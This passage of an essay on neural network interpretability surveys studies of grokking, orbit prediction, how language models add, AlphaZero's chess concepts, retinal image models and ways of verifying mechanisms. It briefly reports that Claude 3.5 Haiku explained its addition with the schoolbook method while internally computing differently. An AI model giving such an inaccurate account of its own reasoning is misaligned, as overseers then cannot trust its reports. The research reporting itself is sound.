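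The grokking networks are also much smaller than the networks people use. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to decode one layer that did one task with one circuit, and they warned that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist at the University of California, San Diego, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" of what today's networks do. The results refute the claim that an unfamiliar mechanism must be unintelligible. But they are weak evidence about how often people could decode one in a network trained on language or photographs, where they have no existing theory for choosing which basis to try.

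## Fourth view: much of what networks learn has no short description

*Gradient descent*, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights to lower its error, does not distinguish a general rule from a partial one that helps on only a few inputs. If a network gets slightly better at subtraction by learning that certain pairs of numbers give an answer between 150 and 180, training will keep that rule and then add others. A network could become very accurate through thousands of such rules without containing any general method. Even if someone listed the rules, nobody could hold the list in mind or use it to predict what the network would do in a new case.

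As in grokking, weight decay can work against this by favouring a general circuit, but only if an efficient one exists. There is one for clock arithmetic, but there may not be one for recognising a cat or continuing a conversation. Some training methods also spread the work across many neurons. Freiesleben and König give the example of dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training and so penalises reliance on individual ones. They add that removing a neuron that seems to represent wings hardly changes a bird classifier's answers.

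In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording suggested understanding a network through its design, goal and learning rule rather than its trained weights. Those three fit into a few pages of code, while the weights reflect the complexity of the data.

### The alien computer

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, used a parable to describe a related worry. Explorers find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can watch its memory cells switch on and off, but the program depends on a way of organising data that no human has thought of.

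To show how hard this would be, the parable describes someone who has never heard of a hash table trying to discover the idea from the memory of an ordinary computer. A hash table converts each item's name into a number and stores the item at that address, so a program can find it without searching. The pattern in memory depends on which items the table holds, where the computer puts the table, and sometimes a random number the program picks when it starts. A computer scientist might recognise the scheme, but someone without the concept would not know what to look for. The parable recommends working on the problems that computers solve, since that is how people invented hash tables. For AI, this would mean studying how thinking works, starting with one's own.

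The parable does not quite support the fourth view, because a hash table has a short description and the explorers just lack the concept of one. A network could likewise seem to have no short description only because nobody has yet thought of the right concept.

Dmitry Vaintrob agrees with only about half of the parable. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, he replies that physics is an alien computer that people have already decoded. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists put together rules for which orbits an atom allows. Everyone admitted that the rules made no sense, but they roughly worked, and Werner Heisenberg found a better theory by reworking a table of numbers from the old one. Vaintrob concludes that rough and partly wrong models can lead to the right one, and that the order of the discoveries matters little.

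Readers suggested that physics might be easier because physicists have almost unlimited data and can easily test a theory. They added that physics is more *compositional* than biology or economics, meaning that someone who understands the parts can usually understand the whole. One reply was that researchers can experiment on networks even more freely than on nature, though networks are messier and harder to describe with elegant mathematics. But experiments worked in physics because there were short laws to find, and the fourth view is that networks don't generally have them.

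### Orbits without Newton

Planetary orbits are a good test because they follow one short, known law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

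They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

1. They trained the network further to predict the strength of the force on a planet instead of its next position. A network already organised around Newton's law should find this easy.
2. They included two true force values from each test system in this training, so that only the distance changed within a system. Without them the task would be unfair, because a planet's positions reveal almost nothing about its own mass.
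3. They applied *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the forces the network predicted. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
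| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

As a control, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas. Three of the five do not contain the distance, and this kind of search always returns a formula, even if none fits well. The nonsensical results probably show only that no short formula fitted well. There is stronger evidence that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without being organised around the law that produced them. Vafa and other colleagues found a similar gap in 2024 in a network trained on New York taxi routes. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but its answers implied a map with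 impossible streets.

The 2025 paper also hints at what such networks learn instead. The researchers took a network that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept only as much of the board as it needed to list the legal moves. A person would not represent the game that way, but the strategy is easy to describe.

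Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how Vafa's team had presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances, let alone forces. Liu's team used the coordinates themselves and added noise to them during training, which taught the network to correct small errors.

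With these changes the network predicted orbits well, but it mainly represented ellipses rather than forces. Ellipses were Johannes Kepler's description of orbits, which came before Newton's. The researchers then varied how many past positions the network could see and measured how accurately a simple formula could read each quantity from the network's internal numbers, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

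| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last comes from gravity. A network given only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and predict more accurately, because noise in any one position matters less. Training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's method over Newton's.

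So a network that lacks Newton's law may still have a short description. But the evidence for ellipses is incomplete. Reading a quantity from a network does not prove that the network uses it, and the researchers had to know in advance what to look for. They also used simpler data, with one planet and a single time step.

### The same picture with different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same outputs but work very differently inside. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Each neuron's values across all the pixels also form an image, which shows everything the neuron does.

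One of the networks draws a skull. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred this network over many generations by picking the images they liked from sets of random variations. The researchers then took a second network with an equivalent layout, started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons handle the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, the two sides match only in the final layer, and changing a weight just distorts the skull.

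Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* because separate parts of the network handle what should be one idea, such as the two matching sides of a face. They also call it *entangled* because things that should be independent change together. They suspect that training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, including in large language models.

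As with modular multiplication, the network might only look disordered because it is being viewed in the wrong basis. The researchers tried another basis, and also changed the weights in random directions, which avoids choosing a basis for the neurons. The trained network's skull image still lost its shape, while the bred network's still varied in sensible ways. This makes a hidden simple structure less likely but does not rule it out.

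More seriously, the experiment does not test generalisation. Training covered every pixel of the one image, so there were no unseen cases, and nothing rewarded the network for learning that skulls are symmetrical. The bred network also had an advantage, because people chose which images survived and people tend to like symmetry.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. When earlier researchers used Picbreeder's own evolutionary method to reproduce a fixed target image, the networks were also bloated. The order in which features are learned may matter more. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later features could build on that symmetry.

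For language models, the paper's evidence is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single method of adding, or it may just have covered more cases with separate methods. Kumar and colleagues also cite researchers who looked inside an Othello network and found many narrow rules. One applies only when a player has just moved to square A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied.

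### How language models add

Addition allows a more direct test, because researchers can look inside a language model for either one method or many.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for each of the four basic operations. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one neuron responds to 226 − 68 because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range.

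Weak rules like this can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose some neurons favour answers from 150 to 180, others favour answers ending in 8, and others favour answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three rules.

To check that the model relied on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Each problem uses several kinds of rule, so the remaining ones could partly make up for the loss.

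Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a much more orderly method. The models they studied represent each number with a linear part that grows with the number and four circular parts that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this a generalised helix. To add two numbers, GPT-J, an older open model, copies both helices to the end of the text, combines them into the helix of the sum, and reads off the answer. This is essentially the rotation method from clock arithmetic, applied to ordinary addition.

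They tested this by running the model on one sum and replacing its internal numbers for the first input with those the helix formula gives for a different input. This raised the score of the new answer by 7.21. Using the model's real internal numbers for the different input raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix formula raised it by 3.09.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path uses approximate sizes to estimate the sum at roughly 92. A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations,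 but had developed its own way of adding during training.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could move six places round it. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer, help to add numbers, months and days.

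Each group of these neurons finds the remainder of the sum for one dial. Goodfire, the interpretability company that did the research, reports in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the model works on the dials in parallel. For 8 + 6, the remainders are 0 on the dial with 2 places, 4 on the dial with 5 and 4 on the dial with 10. A dial with 100 places separates 14 from 4 or 24, but it is imprecise, which may be why the model also needs the smaller dials.

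The studies differ in which models they covered and in what they described.

| Study | Models | What the researchers described |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Individual neurons |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | How the model represents and combines numbers |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features and the paths between them |
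| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | A group of neurons shared by several tasks |

Differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the first two studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of it probably comes from describing the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to the ten-place dial might be active when the answer ends in 7, 8 or 9. It seems to follow a rule about last digits when examined alone, but it is part of a rotation when examined with other neurons that respond to the same dial. Claude's two paths are consistent with this explanation, since one gives the answer's rough size and the other gives its position on the ten-place dial.

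Some disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for waves but considered waves only part of the mechanism. They studied four operations with numbers up to 1,000, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on adding numbers below 100. On division and multiplication, the helix formula captured less of what GPT-J used than a general-purpose summary of the same size. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, so even if it uses the rotation method, it does so imprecisely.

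Addition is weaker evidence for the fourth view than it seemed in 2024. Nikankin's team could match 91% of the important neurons to patterns that people recognise, and later work showed that some of these patterns belong to a common scheme. But the scheme does not yet explain everything. Goodfire's researchers had to strengthen the dials to many times their natural level to change the model's answers, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete". They also say they would not have found the mechanism without earlier work on how models represent numbers.

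### Could training produce cleaner mechanisms?

If messy mechanisms come from the way people train networks, different training might produce tidier ones. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might help. A network that had to draw trillions of skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical, perhaps through a late reorganisation like grokking. But they expect the problem to persist where examples are scarce, such as at the frontiers of science.

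Researchers have looked for such a reorganisation in arithmetic in only one language model, and they found little sign of it. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000 of its training. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, and no other method replaced them. Longer training or a different way of representing numbers might have changed this. The models in the study treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it harder to learn the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit.

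Changing a network's design can also help. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent forces by limiting its input to two past positions, though that network predicted orbits less accurately.

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more general approach. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Then, for each of some simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

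One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow every step of the circuit for this task. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current hardware handles scattered connections inefficiently. At a given model size, removing more connections made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

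The experiment suggests that some of the complexity in ordinary networks is avoidable. But the researchers chose tasks that people can already describe in a sentence or two. A model could have a readable circuit for matching quotation marks even if there is no short description of how it judges whether an argument is convincing.

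## Do concepts grow less human as systems surpass people?

People already add numbers and recognise cats well, so a network could do both with human concepts, even if it often uses others. A system that outperforms every person may need concepts that nobody has. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a guess about when that would begin. He wrote the post after long discussions with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

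### Olah's curve

The guess is a curve that shows how easily people can interpret models as the models get stronger. It has four stretches:

- *Simple models are easy to read.* A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each input counts.
- *Middling models are confusing.* They don't have room for the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones that only roughly track the real thing.
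- *Models near human ability are crisp.* They have room for the full concepts. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier.
- *Models beyond human ability are crisp but alien.* Their concepts are still well defined, but people don't have them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis would roughly predict the rise towards human level. But the post supports that rise with a single comparison, and in Muttenthaler's odd-one-out tests, larger vision networks matched people's choices hardly any better than smaller ones did. Both findings could be right, because a network can form clearly defined concepts that differ from people's.

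The final fall in interpretability happens because the concepts become unfamiliar to people. If the concepts of very strong models stay crisp, they may still have short descriptions, and people might be able to learn them. Hubinger thought the fall resulted from having an unaided person interpret the model. With an "amplified" overseer, a person helped by AI systems, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high level. That is plausible, but the person would depend on the AI systems' explanations and would need a way to check them.

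*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that only some kinds of concept will grow less human as systems surpass people. There may be no better way to pick out dogs or tables than by the features people use, so those concepts should stay familiar. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change, since people keep replacing their own concepts in physics with more useful ones. The essay also expects new concepts in specialised domains such as chess, where people invent concepts for a particular purpose.

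No single point on the curve marks "human level" either, because a system can be far ahead of people at one task and behind at another. Even superhuman Go programs have weaknesses.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for concepts becoming less human, because programs have been stronger than any person for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero is especially useful because it learned only by playing against itself, so it can't have copied its concepts from people.

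In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for human concepts using *linear probes*. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a layer's internal numbers to predict something about the position, such as whether the player to move is in check. The researchers fitted probes for more than a hundred concepts, at every layer and at many stages of training, using up to 100,000 positions for each probe and testing it on others. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network to see what training had added.

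The researchers found many human concepts in the network. Most were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps, when they quickly became readable. Readability usually rose over the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. The researchers also worked out how much each chess piece contributed to the network's evaluation of a position, and the values settled close to those in chess books.

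In some results, AlphaZero's concepts do seem to start becoming less human. The probes' score for "threats" rose during training, then dropped as AlphaZero kept getting stronger. After about 100,000 steps, the balance of material (the total value of each side's pieces) became harder to read from the later layers. When the researchers broke the network's activity into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

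But a lower score doesn't mean that an alien concept has replaced the human one. The researchers took "threats" and "material" from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and a strong player could easily have a better concept of a threat than the one in Stockfish's formula. They also examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest an explanation that any chess player would understand: AlphaZero's network had learned to look a little way ahead, which Stockfish does in a separate part of the program.

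A quantity that can be read from a network may also go unused, as in the orbit experiments. Stockfish's "imbalance" measure could be read from the early layers of AlphaZero's network but not from the end of its main body, and it contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluations.

AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from people's. In recorded games, people began with a strong preference for one first move and gradually took up others, while AlphaZero started by trying all the moves about equally and then narrowed them down. Its preferences also varied between training runs. At one point in a well-known opening, the preference for one reply was about 90% in two runs, while the preference for another was over 85% in two others. Grandmasters consider the two replies about equally good, so the runs may have learned the same concepts and differed only in which of two nearly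 equal moves they favoured.

### Early and late layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reported a much steeper decline in another chess network and concluded that its "late layers think like aliens". The network is a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (knights deep in the opponent's territory, protected by pawns). In layers 2 and 5, their most successful kind of probe was right about 80% to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% (guessing would give 50%).

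The numbers don't establish that concepts grow less human as systems surpass people. Lomasov and colleagues studied only one trained network, and its late layers are later steps in one computation, not stronger players. The last layers have to work out how good a move is, and the network may discard the fact that a knight is on an outpost after using it. McGrath and colleagues had suggested something similar about AlphaZero, whose later layers might be choosing moves or computing features that the researchers hadn't listed.

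The high scores in the early layers are also hard to interpret. Lomasov and colleagues report no probe on the raw input, so layer 2 may score well just because it is still close to a description of the board. The input also included the move under consideration, and two of the six concepts were pawn advances on one side of the board or the other. A probe might have detected those partly from the move.

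They also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings useless. Probes fitted on ordinary chess were less accurate there. For knight outposts, for example, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues attribute such drops to the network's reliance on memorised patterns, but the probes had also learned from ordinary positions, so they may account for some of the drop. Probes fitted only on Chess960 often scored even lower, possibly because there were only 40 positions per concept.

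The chess probes show that a self-taught system stronger than any person can contain many human concepts. They are weak evidence about what else it contains, because a probe can find only concepts someone thought to look for.

### Teaching grandmasters

To find concepts without naming them first, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the program's own choices. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then proceeded as follows:

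1. *Extract a candidate.* AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took the line it preferred and some it rejected, and looked for a list of weights v for which v · z⁺ exceeds v · z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers along the preferred and rejected lines. If the plan was to avoid something, the inequality ran the other way. They chose the v with the smallest total weight, which leaves most of the weights at zero.
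2. *Test whether another learner can use it.* The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. A useful concept should help it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. *Test whether it is new.* The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and checked which set of internal numbers could better reconstruct v. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games always did better. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

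Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests. The researchers then taught some of those that passed to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
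|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Each concept had about four puzzles before and four after, so a single lucky guess could change its result.

The players may also have learned more generally to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped settle this. The researchers used such a control for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

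In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less. Without the weakened king, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Provoking a weakness and giving up a queen are both familiar ideas, but combining them for a long-term advantage was surprising. The player who studied this concept went from none right out of four to two.

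Even so, nobody clearly defined the concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what its puzzles have in common, and they warn that their rough description may miss much of the idea. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use a concept that neither they nor the researchers could state.

### Inferring sex from the retina

People have also learned from a network trained on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that the network could infer a patient's sex from these photographs, which eye specialists had not thought possible. Given a random man's photograph and a random woman's, it rated the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

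Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated this. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came close with a network that scored 0.93 after training on photographs of about 85,000 people. It was right 86.5% of the time on new photographs from the same source, but only 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Most of the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Performance also seems to depend on the patients, as Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got only 0.80 with a varied group.

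A Japanese team began instead with features that people can measure. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's retinas looked greener and bluer in the photographs, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was more oval. A combination of such features scored about 0.78 in young adults. Poplin's team reached 0.97, but it had well over a million photographs and the Japanese team had only 111, so the gap between the scores can't simply be attributed to features that people cannot see.

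Parsa Delavari and colleagues used a neural network to form hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ. They mapped the regions that influenced its answers and generated images that it responded to strongly, then tested the resulting hypotheses statistically on real photographs. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) reports that men's eyes were darker around the optic disc and had more prominent blood vessels.

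In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards, they improved by about 2.6 standard deviations, which is a very large effect but doesn't show how accurate they became.

So people could see at least part of the pattern once they knew where to look. Ophthalmologists had little reason to look for it before, because they normally know a patient's sex and predicting it has no medical use. Their failure to notice it earlier is therefore weak evidence of a limit on human perception.

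It is less clear that the ophthalmologists learned the same cue as the networks. Korot's results suggest that the fovea is important, and the specialists who examined Poplin's network also repeatedly noticed the area around the fovea, but Delavari's features mostly concern the optic disc and blood vessels. A network may use all of these regions, in which case people have learned only part of its method.

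People can also learn to recognise a pattern without being able to explain it. In a discussion of medical images, *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* cites experiments from more than fifty years ago in which people learned to sort images into categories without explicit knowledge of what defined them. Such recognition may be enough to predict what a network will do, but it is much less useful for understanding why the network does it.

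### New words for a model's concepts

With language models, another possibility is to ask the model itself. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that existing words are not enough for people to understand AI, because people and machines have different concepts. It proposes new words (neologisms) for human concepts that people want to teach models and for model concepts that people need to learn.

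*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea mainly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The researchers added an invented word to the model's vocabulary and put it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", followed by answers that shared a trait, such as being one sentence long. Training changed only the list of numbers that represents the new word. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant.

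The model's description might be made up, so they replaced the new word with the description and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| What the training answers had in common | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
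| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average for all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an early experiment, one of the synonyms Gemma gave for an invented word meaning a one-sentence answer was "lack". Hewitt and colleagues took this for a failure, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the typical reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had never seen the invented word, from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they have similar effects on models but people see no connection between their meanings.

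The replacement test shows that a description has the right effect, but not that it is correct. For wrong answers, the long description included instructions to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. Following those instructions produces wrong answers, but it poorly describes what the training examples had in common. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the final descriptions from Gemma's questionnaire replies, and it may have picked up some clues from how Gemma wrote.

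People also already had most of the concepts, such as brevity and flattery. The closest thing to a machine concept was an answer that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put a few examples in the request instead. But the experiment tested only whether the word could control the answers, and not the more interesting question of whether the model could explain what made an answer more probable.

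In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, Hewitt writes that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned. He suggests that they may do worse when a concept is less closely tied to particular words. If so, the method would be least reliable for unfamiliar concepts, which are the reason to use it.

### Concepts people cannot learn

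The successes with grandmasters came from concepts that a student network had already been able to learn. The other 97.6% of candidates, which the grandmasters never saw, were not necessarily beyond human understanding. Schut and colleagues expected many of the candidates to be familiar ideas or to apply to a single position, and others may have been noise. But some may have been real concepts that needed more examples or built on ideas the student network lacked.

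The student was also a poor stand-in for a person, because it had the same design as its teacher and shared its early training. It might easily learn concepts that people would find very hard and miss others that a grandmaster would find obvious. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's internal numbers, which excluded any with a more complicated form. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but it gives no estimate of how much they can't.

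Nor do the two concepts on which the grandmasters got worse show that anything is unlearnable. The players had little time and few examples, and the later puzzles may have been harder. A convincing negative result would need much more:

- Removing the concept from the network should make it play worse, which would show that the concept is real and that the network uses it.
- A network with a different design should be able to learn it from examples, so that the failure cannot be blamed on bad examples.
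- People should fail to learn it even with plenty of time, feedback and several teaching methods, and should do no better than a group that studied unrelated positions.
- The same people should succeed with other concepts taught in the same way.

Even this would show only that people had failed to learn the concept with the available teaching methods. A better explanation might still make it learnable, as happened with modular multiplication once Nguyen put the numbers in the right order.

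Testing Olah's curve itself would require comparing systems of different ability. Researchers could extract concepts from saved versions of AlphaZero, from below human strength to far above it, and teach a random sample to strong players without first selecting for teachability. If the players learned a smaller share of the concepts from stronger versions, while other networks could still learn all of them, that would be good evidence for the curve's final fall. If the difference disappeared when the players had help from a computer, that would support Hubinger's reply.

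## Can a claimed mechanism be verified?

An account of how a network works can predict all of its outputs and still misdescribe the computation. Suppose a network has to decide whether the sum of two whole numbers is even. It could add the numbers and check the total, or check whether each number is odd and compare the results without adding. Both methods give the same answer for every pair, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one the network uses. A *faithful* explanation describes the steps the network actually takes, and researchers need evidence from inside the network to show that an explanation is faithful.

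### Tests that interfere with the network

*Ablation* means removing part of a network, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measuring how much accuracy falls. If it falls sharply, the network depends on that part. If accuracy stays high when researchers remove everything except the parts in their account, those parts are enough for the task. Nanda's team did both tests with the five frequencies in their modular-addition network. But ablation doesn't show what a part computes. Removing the neurons that hold the first number would ruin the even-or-odd network's accuracy whichever method it used. The size of the drop can also mislead, because other parts may compensate for the missing one, or because the removal produces internal values that never occurred in training.

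*Activation swapping* gives more specific evidence. Researchers run the network on two inputs, say 2 + 4 and 3 + 4, and copy one part's internal values from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from "even" to "odd", that part carries information about the first number that influences the answer. It might hold the whole number 3, or only the fact that 3 is odd. The answer would change either way, so to tell which, researchers would also have to check whether the part's values are the same for 3 and 5.

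Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more systematic version called *causal abstraction*. Researchers write their account as an algorithm with named steps and map each step to a part of the network. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, for many pairs of inputs, and score the algorithm by how often the two outputs agree. A high score shows that the algorithm predicts how the network reacts to interference, which is much harder than predicting its normal answers. But the score covers only the steps and inputs the researchers tried, and it depends on the mapping they chose.

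### Three accounts of the same permutation networks

Three teams studied small networks with the same design and task, and each explained them differently. The task was to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. If three cards start in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. Five cards have 120 permutations, which form 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives arbitrary symbols for two permutations and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

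Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the rotation algorithm. Mathematicians can give each permutation a matrix, a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. They call such a scheme a *representation*. On the matrix account, the network works as follows:

1. It looks up the matrices of the two inputs.
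2. It multiplies them.
3. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

If the candidate is right, undoing it puts every card back where it started. The resulting matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives the highest possible diagonal sum. Rotating a dial by an angle θ is a special case, with a 2 × 2 matrix whose diagonal sum is 2 cos θ.

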